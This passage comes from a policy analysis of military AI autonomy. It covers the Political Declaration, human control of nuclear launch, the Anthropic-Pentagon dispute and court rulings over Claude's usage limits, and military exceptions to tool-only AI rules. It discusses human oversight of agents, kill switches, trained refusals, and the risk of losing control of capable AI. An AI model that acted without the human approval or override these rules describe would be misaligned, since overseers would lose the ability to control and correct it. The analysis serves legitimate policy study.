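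If the United States followed the proposed rules and a rival broke them, the disadvantage to American forces would depend on the weapon. In a war over Taiwan, they might badly need drones that can find ships under heavy jamming, but the two-part proposal would probably restrict these drones rather than ban them, depending on how it treated the ships' crews. Giving up weapons that pick out individual people would matter less, since soldiers could still aim at people themselves. It could still hurt American forces in trench warfare, where small drones already hunt individual soldiers and jamming often cuts the pilot's link. The non-compliance argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about banning anti-ship drones, but a weaker reason to avoid all bans.

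### The Political Declaration

The United States offers other governments its own approach instead of a treaty. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary "code of conduct", according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021), but the proposal got little support. In February 2023, three weeks after the revised directive took effect, the State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague.

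The final version, from November 2023, contains ten measures, and much of it resembles the directive. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They also agree to make it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

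In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States stressed that the measures apply to every military use of AI. That is an advantage over the proposed treaty, which would not cover software that only suggests targets to a person. Such software may already influence far more strikes than autonomous weapons do.

The declaration does not solve the problem of non-compliance. If rivals might break a binding treaty, they have even less reason to follow a voluntary text they haven't endorsed, and states that do endorse it face no inspections or penalties. It is probably most useful among allies, who can agree on testing standards and share what they learn. A country could also endorse it and support a treaty, since none of the declaration's ten measures conflicts with a ban.

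### Why nuclear weapons are different

The United States does limit autonomy in the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal 2025, though as a statement of policy rather than a prohibition.

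Requiring a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons changed little for the military. American practice already reserved that decision for the president, so no commander had to give up a weapon or a tactic. The United States also does not need a machine's speed to retaliate, because its missile submarines would probably survive a surprise attack. The president could therefore take another ten minutes to decide, whereas a drone operator who loses the radio link may lose the target.

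A drone that wrongly attacks one vehicle in a hundred may still be better than the alternative, but no plausible benefit would justify even a small chance of launching a nuclear weapon by mistake. A rule against automating nuclear launch also makes sense even if rivals ignore it, because an accidental American launch would be a catastrophe for the United States whatever Russia had automated.

The line is also simple to state because it concerns one decision by a single person, who may never have to make it, whereas a war with autonomous drones could involve thousands of engagements a day against many kinds of target. It still leaves room for interpretation. A person must take part at each critical step, but software may sort the warning data that person sees, and a president with minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust the software.

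The United States has been less willing to accept international versions of its own rule on human control over nuclear launch decisions. The first draft of the Political Declaration included human control over nuclear use, but the final version dropped it. In 2025 the UN First Committee voted 115 to 8 for a resolution on human control and oversight in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The resolution covered the systems around the launch decision as well as the decision itself, which went beyond the American commitment and may explain the US vote. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 stays closer to existing US policy, but would turn the rule on launch decisions into a legal ban that a later president could not drop by issuing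 a new nuclear policy.

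## When an AI supplier's limits are stricter than the directive

A supplier can refuse to let the Pentagon use its product in autonomous weapons, even if senior officials would approve the weapons under Directive 3000.09. The AI company Anthropic refused this use of its model, Claude, and in February 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude the company from military work. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the Pentagon could do so.

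### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. The Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

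Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it could not enforce these limits by technical means and relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. For about two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

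Anthropic's policy was stricter than the directive in one respect. Suppose developers used Claude to decide which of 40 armed drones should attack which vehicle, with nobody choosing the vehicles. Three senior officials could approve that system under the directive, but the policy would prohibit it. The policy was looser about software that advises people and, on its face, did not stop an analyst from asking Claude to suggest targets for a commander to approve.

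### What the Pentagon demanded

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also takes part in the senior review before development. Without its own limit, Anthropic would have depended partly on his judgment about whether a weapon using Claude was safe enough to build.

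On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers, ordering the department in a memo to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

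Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### Whether today's models are reliable enough

Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Amodei told Michael that the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. Language models can produce answers their developers did not intend, and the risk is greater when a model acts with little supervision. Nobody can undo a drone strike on the wrong vehicle, whereas a lawyer can correct Claude's misreading of a contract.

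The directive requires realistic testing, so officials should reject an unreliable weapon anyway. Anthropic still had reasons not to rely on that process, because the directive includes a waiver and exemptions and sets no maximum failure rate. A developer may also know about odd behaviour that a given set of weapon trials would miss. But testers who know the weapon and its mission may find that a model does one narrow task well, even if its developer considers it unfit for autonomous warfare in general. The department already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for use.

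Concerns about reliability alone would justify a limit only until a weapon had passed demanding tests. But Anthropic also said that removing limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that no test result could settle. Amodei still accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore trying to control the use of its own model, and the Pentagon remained free to build the same weapon with another company's.

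### Whether a vendor should decide

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials answerable to them should decide how the military uses force within the law. Joel Thayer filed a brief supporting the government for a conservative policy group. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

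This argument has practical as well as constitutional force. A military system may contain software from several companies. If each company had its own definition of autonomous warfare, officers would have to follow the strictest one, or find out during a crisis which definition applied. Voters can remove a president whose weapons policy they dislike, but they can't vote on a company's usage policy. Anthropic could also tighten its terms in a later contract, after the military had come to depend on Claude.

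Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions. Michael also said an Anthropic executive questioned the use of its technology in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

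The argument about democratic authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy another model. It is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, because Anthropic can't veto military decisions if it sells nothing to the military.

### The penalty

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer emails from airline customers.

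The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying products for certain national security systems. Two days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The Pentagon also required contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

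Hegseth used two laws. The first, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court, so there are two sets of rulings.

### The court rulings

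| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | Federal court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and granted a permanent injunction |
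| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process before imposing the penalty. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

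Lin reasoned partly that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The government also changed its explanation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model on the military's systems, government lawyers argued instead that it might supply a corrupted new version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

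In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a different law, the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that a company "manipulates" a product when it trains the product not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

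The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is easy to accept for the two statutes, whose wording differs, but harder for free speech, because Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had brought on the penalty, while the majority blamed its refusal of the contract term. Michael's memo supports both findings, listing the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for the increased risk. Because the refusal and the criticism happened together, it is difficult to tell whether a silent refusal would have led to the same result.

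The rulings also describe different kinds of limit. Lin considered a contractual promise that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, while the majority relied on restrictions that the company trains into Claude. The majority's evidence included times a model had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At least one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

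The majority's reading of the 2018 act could matter more to other suppliers than what happens to Anthropic's contract. Under that reading, if a company accepted "any lawful use" in writing but trained its model to refuse to direct an attack without a person's approval, the Pentagon could treat the training as a supply chain risk, whatever the reason for it. National Law Review's article applies the same reasoning to ordinary software, since a company that can cut off a customer for not paying can also deny the government access.

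The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

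Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January memo required new AI contracts to include the "any lawful use" wording, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. In an internal message that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his description is weak evidence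 of what the deal contained. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so they evidently shared his worry about the Pentagon's response.

An "any lawful use" clause restricts autonomous weapons very little, because no US law bans them in general. It may even be looser than the directive, which is an internal policy. A use that broke the directive might still be lawful, and the supplier would then have no contractual ground to object. The Pentagon would still have to follow the directive, but no one else could enforce it.

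A contract can also limit its ban on autonomous use to cases where law or department policy requires human control. Such a clause would seldom prohibit anything once officials had approved a weapon, because the directive's standard of human judgment does not require a person to approve each strike. It is therefore less of a compromise between Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's than it appears.

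The table applies the three kinds of term to the earlier example of a strike drone that searches a marked square without a radio link, assuming that a supplier's model chooses the drone's targets.

| Change in the rules | Contract prohibits autonomous use outright | Contract prohibits it only where law or policy requires human control | Contract allows any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and senior officials approve the drone under the 2023 directive | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
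| The deputy secretary waives the review | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A new directive requires a person to approve each target | Prohibited | Prohibited | Probably allowed by the contract, though the directive forbids it |
| A later directive drops that requirement | Prohibited | Allowed again | Allowed |
| Congress requires that operators can always intervene | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

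In the middle column, the secretary can tighten or loosen the supplier's limit by reissuing the directive, without negotiating with the supplier. The limit might be loosened even if the supplier's engineers had no new evidence that their model had become safer. Trump has already ordered an update to the directive and yearly reviews after that, so the meaning of such a clause could change every year after a company signs it.

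A company could try to avoid this by tying its contract to the directive as it stood on a particular date. If officials later abolished the senior review, the contract would still require it for weapons that used the company's model. But a contract tied to the 2023 text would also preserve its exemptions and waiver. The contract would therefore guarantee only a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and would not keep the company's model out of them.

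A company that wants a firmer limit must therefore define the prohibited use itself, as Anthropic did. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" clearly covers a drone that hunts soldiers without supervision, but it is less clear whether it covers an interceptor that rams crewless drones while an operator watches. Borrowing the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would settle more cases, as long as the contract copied the wording instead of citing the directive, which the Pentagon can change.

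### Memorandum 11's rules for suppliers

Memorandum 11, which Trump signed in June 2026, turned parts of the Pentagon's position into general rules for suppliers. Under the memorandum, no company may have the ability to disable a system that the military depends on. Officials are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policy, though they can waive this requirement for up to a year.

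The rule on disabling systems has a clear military purpose. If a company could switch off a planning system remotely, an enemy who hacked the company might be able to as well, and a commercial dispute could interrupt an operation. The rule would probably affect a company that ran its model on its own servers and could cut off a unit for breaking its usage policy. Claude Gov appears to comply already, because Anthropic cannot shut down a copy that the military is running.

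Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare would not break this rule by itself, since a promise about use doesn't let the company shut the model off. But the rule takes away the most direct way to enforce such a promise. If the Pentagon broke it, the company could complain, sue or decline to renew the contract, but it might never find out, because it can't see how the military uses the model.

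Trained refusals are harder to classify. Suppose a model plans supply routes and surveillance flights but refuses to assign armed drones to targets. The company has not switched the system off, but an officer who had planned an attack around the model assigning targets would see little difference between a refusal and a shutdown. The Pentagon might argue that the company had disabled part of the system in advance. The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" would help that argument, although the court was interpreting a different rule.

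The rule on ending contracts is milder than what Hegseth announced in February. It ends a supplier's business with the government without requiring other companies to avoid that supplier. Lin accepted that the government could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She distinguished the government's power as a customer, where courts give it more latitude, from its power to penalize a company. A termination under the memorandum would look more like a customer's decision, so a supplier would probably find it harder to overturn. The supplier could still sue if officials had ended the contract to punish criticism.

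Much depends on what counts as departing from the policy. If a company openly states its limit and never signs a contract, officials have no contract to end. A company that signs and then enforces a limit the contract does not contain has clearly departed from the policy. A company whose existing contract contains a restriction that officials now want removed, as Anthropic's did, falls between these cases. If each refusal to renegotiate counted as a departure, the word "repeatedly" would give such a company little protection.

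The waiver matters when the military can't replace a product quickly. In February the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. A waiver of up to a year would allow more time to test a replacement, and a supplier whose model nobody else could match might keep its restrictions during that time. A small company with several competitors would be less likely to get one. A waiver under the memorandum would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because Claude is excluded under the 2018 act.

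## What review instead of prohibition implies for tool-only commitments

Anthropic's refusal kept one company's model out of autonomous weapons, but a tool-only rule would bind every AI developer in a country. Its drafters would have to decide whether it also bound the armed forces. If they wanted an exception, they could copy Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

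### Armed forces in tool-only proposals

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) is concerned with systems that combine high autonomy, expert-level intelligence and broad generality, the ability to do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained them for. He doesn't want to ban every machine that acts alone. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so he would leave it under roughly its current regulation.

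His scheme sorts AI into tiers. In the upper tiers, a developer has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one of the three properties | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits, which the authority approves |
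| Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the last row is a flat ban, and states could lift it by international agreement. When Aguirre wrote, no company had exceeded the training limit of 10²⁷ calculations. The third row would probably work as a ban for now, because he thinks nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will do what people want. But as written, even this proposal relies largely on review. It differs from the Pentagon's version mainly in who reviews the system and how much the developer has to prove.

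The tiers contain no exemption for armed forces, and Aguirre lists the exemption of military AI among the flaws of the European Union's AI law. He also writes that any AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". His national security proposals cover secure chips, verified software and scientific research, but include no procedure for approving a weapon. He would rely partly on liability, making developers pay for harm even when they were not at fault, but people harmed in combat can rarely sue the force that attacked them.

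*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a stricter norm, a social taboo. Generally intelligent systems could suggest actions for a person to approve and take responsibility for, but could act by themselves only in contained settings that affected nobody without consent. Narrow AI could still act on the public autonomously. Enemy soldiers don't consent to an attack, so the taboo would presumably stop a general system from attacking by itself but allow a narrow one like the radar-hunting Harpy. The paper concedes that the line between narrow and general AI is always a judgement call.

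### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU AI Act is an example of how a broad civilian law deals with armed forces, though it isn't a tool-only rule, since it allows many systems to act by themselves. Its *Article 2* excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act in July, kept this exclusion.

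Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI from the law. National security is the responsibility of each member state under the EU's treaties, and the lawmakers considered public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if international law had specific rules on autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but the talks in Geneva have not yet produced a treaty.

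The recital also covers systems that move between military and civilian use.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army uses a civilian system, modified or not | Not to the army's use |
| A hospital or police force starts using a military system | Yes, and the new user must make sure the system complies |
| A company sells one system for both purposes | Yes, and the company must make sure it complies, but the Act doesn't restrict the army's use |

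The exclusion is looser than the US directive in one respect, because it has no conditions. A member state may review its own military AI, but the Act doesn't require it to. The exclusion is also difficult to apply because national security is hard to separate from public security, as *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points out. The post also argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. The same surveillance drone might serve national security when an intelligence service flies it over a border, and public security when police fly it over a football crowd.

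The second row of the table matters most for a tool-only rule. The Act applies to a military system when someone puts it to civilian use, but not when a company develops it for an army. This limit is reasonable for a law that mainly regulates how people sell and use AI, but it would be a serious gap in a rule meant to prevent some kinds of AI from existing.

### From a weapons rule to a rule about agents

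Five parts of the directive would have counterparts in a tool-only rule that made a similar exception. The right-hand column is hypothetical.

| Part | Directive 3000.09 | Tool-only rule with a military exception |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention | The AI acts without a person's approval |
| Exempt classes | Four classes skip the senior review | Some kinds of agent skip it, such as those that a person supervises |
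| Reviewers | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Officials of the department that wants the agent |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can grant one for urgent military need | A senior official of the same department can grant one |
| Amendment | The secretary or deputy secretary reissues the text | The department rewrites its own review procedure |

The threshold is harder to define for agents than for weapons. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on how to interrupt AI agents, describes a scale of autonomy. Tools at the bottom only propose actions for a person to approve. Systems higher up carry out well-defined subtasks, or hand control back when something unexpected happens. Systems at the top run continuously, subject only to a human override. A strict tool-only rule would allow only the bottom of this scale, whereas the directive lets officials approve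 a weapon at any point on it.

Drafters would also have to decide what a person approves. If one click can approve a plan with 500 steps, almost any agent counts as a tool, and Aguirre fears that people's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The directive's target groups don't include general classes of target. Under a similar tool-only rule, a person would have to approve a list of particular actions, and approving a goal wouldn't count.

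Another choice is which software to regulate. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, criticises the G7 countries' principles for concentrating on AI models. It argues that agency comes from the software around the model, which gives the model permission to use tools and keeps it working in a loop. Defining the regulated object by its use of AI is also difficult. In his article for CSIS, Allen asked whether the whole F-35 fighter programme would count as building AI-enabled weapons if its engineers used machine learning to improve one sensor.

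The directive assumes the Pentagon may build what it likes, so when it exempts unarmed drones and cyber operations, other policies continue to govern them. A tool-only rule starts from a prohibition, so if its military exception copied the directive's list of exemptions, everything on the list would escape both the prohibition and the review. Drafters would have to say explicitly that whatever the review doesn't cover stays prohibited.

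The reviewers' independence also matters more. The Department of Defense limits its working group on autonomous weapons to federal employees and active-duty service members, so outside experts can't join. The senior officials also belong to the department that wants the weapons. Military officials have good reasons to reject a drone that might hit their own troops, but much less reason to reject an agent because its development might spread a dangerous capability to other industries. That spread is one of the harms that supporters of tool-only AI want to prevent, and the directive's criteria don't cover it.

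A waiver for urgent need would probably be easier to justify for agents than for a particular weapon, because competition to build better agents has no obvious end and an official could cite urgency to avoid almost any delay.

If a legislature passed a tool-only law but let the defence department write the terms of its exception, the department could widen the exception without a vote, perhaps enough to undo the law. Companies and foreign governments would be relying on an internal department document, as an AI supplier does when its contract prohibits only what department policy prohibits.

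### A drone-coordinating agent under the rule

Suppose a country prohibits AI from taking any action outside a test environment until a person has approved that action, but makes an exception for its defence department. The department may build and field AI that acts without approval, subject to a review copied from Directive 3000.09, with the same scope and exempt classes.

The department wants an agent that can command 60 drones, 40 unarmed and 20 carrying warheads. This is close to what the Pentagon has asked industry for. According to Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, by describing the effects, limits and priorities they want. She thinks agents built on large language models are the obvious way to do this, and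 maybe the only one.

A commander tells the agent to find the air-defence launchers in a valley, destroy them before dawn and stay away from the village. The table shows what the agent does during the night.

| Step | Under the rule without an exception | With the military exception |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a search plan | Allowed, because it hasn't acted | Allowed |
| It moves the unarmed drones around as reports come in | Prohibited unless a person approves each move | Allowed, and doesn't trigger senior review |
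| It shows the commander three launchers, the commander selects them, and it sends drones to attack them | Allowed if the person also approved the way it carries out the attacks | Allowed, and doesn't trigger senior review |
| It orders replacement drones from a depot | Prohibited unless a person approves the order | Allowed, and doesn't trigger senior review |
| It breaks into the launchers' computer network and disables part of it | Prohibited without approval | Allowed, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |
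| It loses radio contact, finds a fourth launcher and attacks it | Prohibited | Allowed if senior officials have approved the system or the deputy secretary has waived the review |

If the department designed the agent to select and engage targets by itself, the whole weapon system would need senior approval. If a person selected the targets, the agent could do everything else without senior review. It would still go through testing and legal review, but nobody would have to ask whether the country wanted an AI with that much initiative. A tool-only rule would cover everything the agent does by itself, whereas senior review depends on who selects the target.

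Approving each move would be slow but not impossible. If each of 60 drones needed a new instruction every two minutes for six hours, the agent would make 10,800 decisions. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take 60 hours of work, or ten people for the whole six hours. An army could find ten people, but it wants the agent largely so that one commander can do the work of ten, and each decision would have to wait for a reviewer.

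Davidovic objects even to the third step, in which the commander selects the launchers. An agent of this kind decides which sensors to trust, sends a drone for a second look without asking, and changes its own subgoals when the situation changes. The commander sees three launchers because the agent has interpreted the evidence that way, so Davidovic thinks the commander's judgment has little effect. She concludes that militaries can't justifiably use some agents of this kind in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. Her cases are mostly illustrations, and she acknowledges that it's unclear how far armed forces have progressed with such agents. She also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, has a language-model agent at its centre. Her argument still gives good reason to doubt that selecting targets from an agent's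 list amounts to much control.

Several things that the tool-only rule would have discouraged still exist after the mission. Of these, the agent's skills are the hardest to confine to weapons. The agent can break a goal into steps, assign them to other machines, notice when one fails, and continue for hours without help. A company could use the same skills to run a fleet of delivery vans.

The developer could also sell the trained model to civilian customers with added software that asks for approval before each action. The product would pass a rule based only on that software. Aguirre's test is stricter. A system counts as passive only if it has very little ability to act without direct human control "even under modest modification". Removing the approval step is a modest modification, so the civilian version would fail.

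Finally, a supplier has engineers, simulators, test records and a paying customer. If the government relaxed the rule, that company could enter the civilian market quickly, and it would have a commercial reason to lobby for the change.

How much of this would spread is uncertain. Aguirre expects any AI capability, once developed, to spread because it is software and people find it useful. Classification would slow that down, and an agent trained on secret military data might perform poorly in a warehouse. But engineers who know how to train one agent can train another without using the secret data.

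### Whether narrow weapons conflict with tool-only AI

A radar-hunting drone can choose its target, but it has no plan beyond its search and cannot write software or manage a company. Someone could therefore support both Directive 3000.09 for such weapons and a ban on general agents. Aguirre's tiers allow for this, since a weapon that is strong only in autonomy would fall into the lowest regulated tier, though its use would justify close scrutiny.

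This works for the Harpy, but the directive doesn't distinguish narrow weapons from general ones. The same officials would review a language-model agent that selected targets, under the same criteria. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two rules are compatible for the weapons that existed when officials wrote the directive, but not for the agents the Pentagon now wants.

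One of the department's own principles might support tool-only commitments. The directive requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. A reviewer who took this seriously could refuse a general agent because nobody can list its uses, let alone test them all. But the directive doesn't require this interpretation, and a sponsor could answer that "coordinating drones in a marked valley" is a well-defined use, whatever else the model can do.

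The need for accuracy may also lead developers to make narrow weapons more general. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably. A drone that must recognise an ambulance under a camouflage net may have the same problem, so a developer trying to pass stricter tests might choose a more general model. The safer weapon would then contain more of the technology that a tool-only rule is meant to restrict. However, the drone wouldn't need much ability to plan, so developers could improve its recognition without giving it broad goals.

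### Whether an exception is the price of any rule

Governments may refuse a tool-only rule that binds their armed forces. The EU's lawmakers settled the wording of their military exclusion in the final stages of negotiation, according to Verfassungsblog. The timing is consistent with the exclusion having helped to secure agreement, but it doesn't show that the law would have failed without it. Aguirre admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they badly want "isn't great", but he cites cloned or genetically engineered soldiers as something armed forces probably could have developed and chose not to. Davidovic rejects a ban on language-model agents for battle management as unrealistic.

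A rule with a military exception could still do a lot of good, because it would cover agents in banks, hospitals and offices, where most people would encounter them. If its purpose were to hold a person responsible for decisions about loans or medical treatment, separate arrangements for the army would hardly weaken it.

A military exception undermines a tool-only commitment more if the commitment is meant to prevent people from losing control of very capable AI, because a single developer could cause that harm whether its customer was an army or a bank. Aguirre makes this kind of argument for closing the "gates" to such systems, so an exception would defeat his purpose if it allowed highly capable general agents, but not if it allowed only narrow weapons.

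Needing some exception doesn't justify every exception. A government that insists on missile defences that act in seconds needs an exemption for a few kinds of machine, but it doesn't therefore need agents that order supplies or plan campaigns without approval. The EU's exclusion covers all of these because it depends on the user's purpose, not on what the system does.

### Whether military demand would keep agent development going

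A tool-only rule would reduce commercial demand for agents, since companies couldn't lawfully let them act alone. The armed forces would then be among the few customers left. The administration's $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group covers far more than AI, but even a small part of it could pay for a lot of agent development. That would give AI companies a reason to keep their agent teams instead of switching to tools.

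The total would still probably fall. Davidovic notes that companies outside defence already use language-model agents widely for work such as combining data from many sources. Without those customers, developers would have fewer users to learn from and fewer sales to cover their costs. Military buying might keep agent development going, but not at its present speed. Nobody has measured how much of the progress depends on each kind of customer, so this is a guess about the direction of the change more than its size.

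Demand from smaller countries could spread the technology in another way. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a plan for AI agents in Brazil's armed forces, mentions a possible preference for open models that a country can inspect and run on its own infrastructure. But civilians can download openly released models too, and Aguirre warns that they can usually remove the safeguards. An exception that kept models on classified computers would be much less harmful than one that encouraged developers to release them.

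### Whether a secret review could reassure rivals

China's government can't tell from Directive 3000.09 whether the Pentagon has approved an agent that chooses its own targets, but it can see the prize for drone-coordinating software and the budget request. Even if the review has refused dangerous systems, those refusals can't reassure a rival that never hears of them. Officials in each country could then assume the worst about the other and widen their own exceptions. This is an inference, since the public record doesn't show how Chinese officials interpret the review.

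The senior review, though, was meant to prevent attacks that commanders didn't intend, not to reassure rivals. If it works, it makes accidental escalation less likely whether or not anyone abroad knows about it. Full openness would also have drawbacks. If the Pentagon announced that it had approved a drone only for deserts, an enemy would know where the drone was untested.

Aguirre wants an international agreement on superintelligence with verification strong enough for each side to confirm that its rivals are complying. He proposes limiting computing power because inspectors can measure it through chips that report their use. That might work for the largest systems, but it would probably miss a drone-coordinating agent, which someone could train with far less computing power than his limit allows and run on a few machines in a command post.

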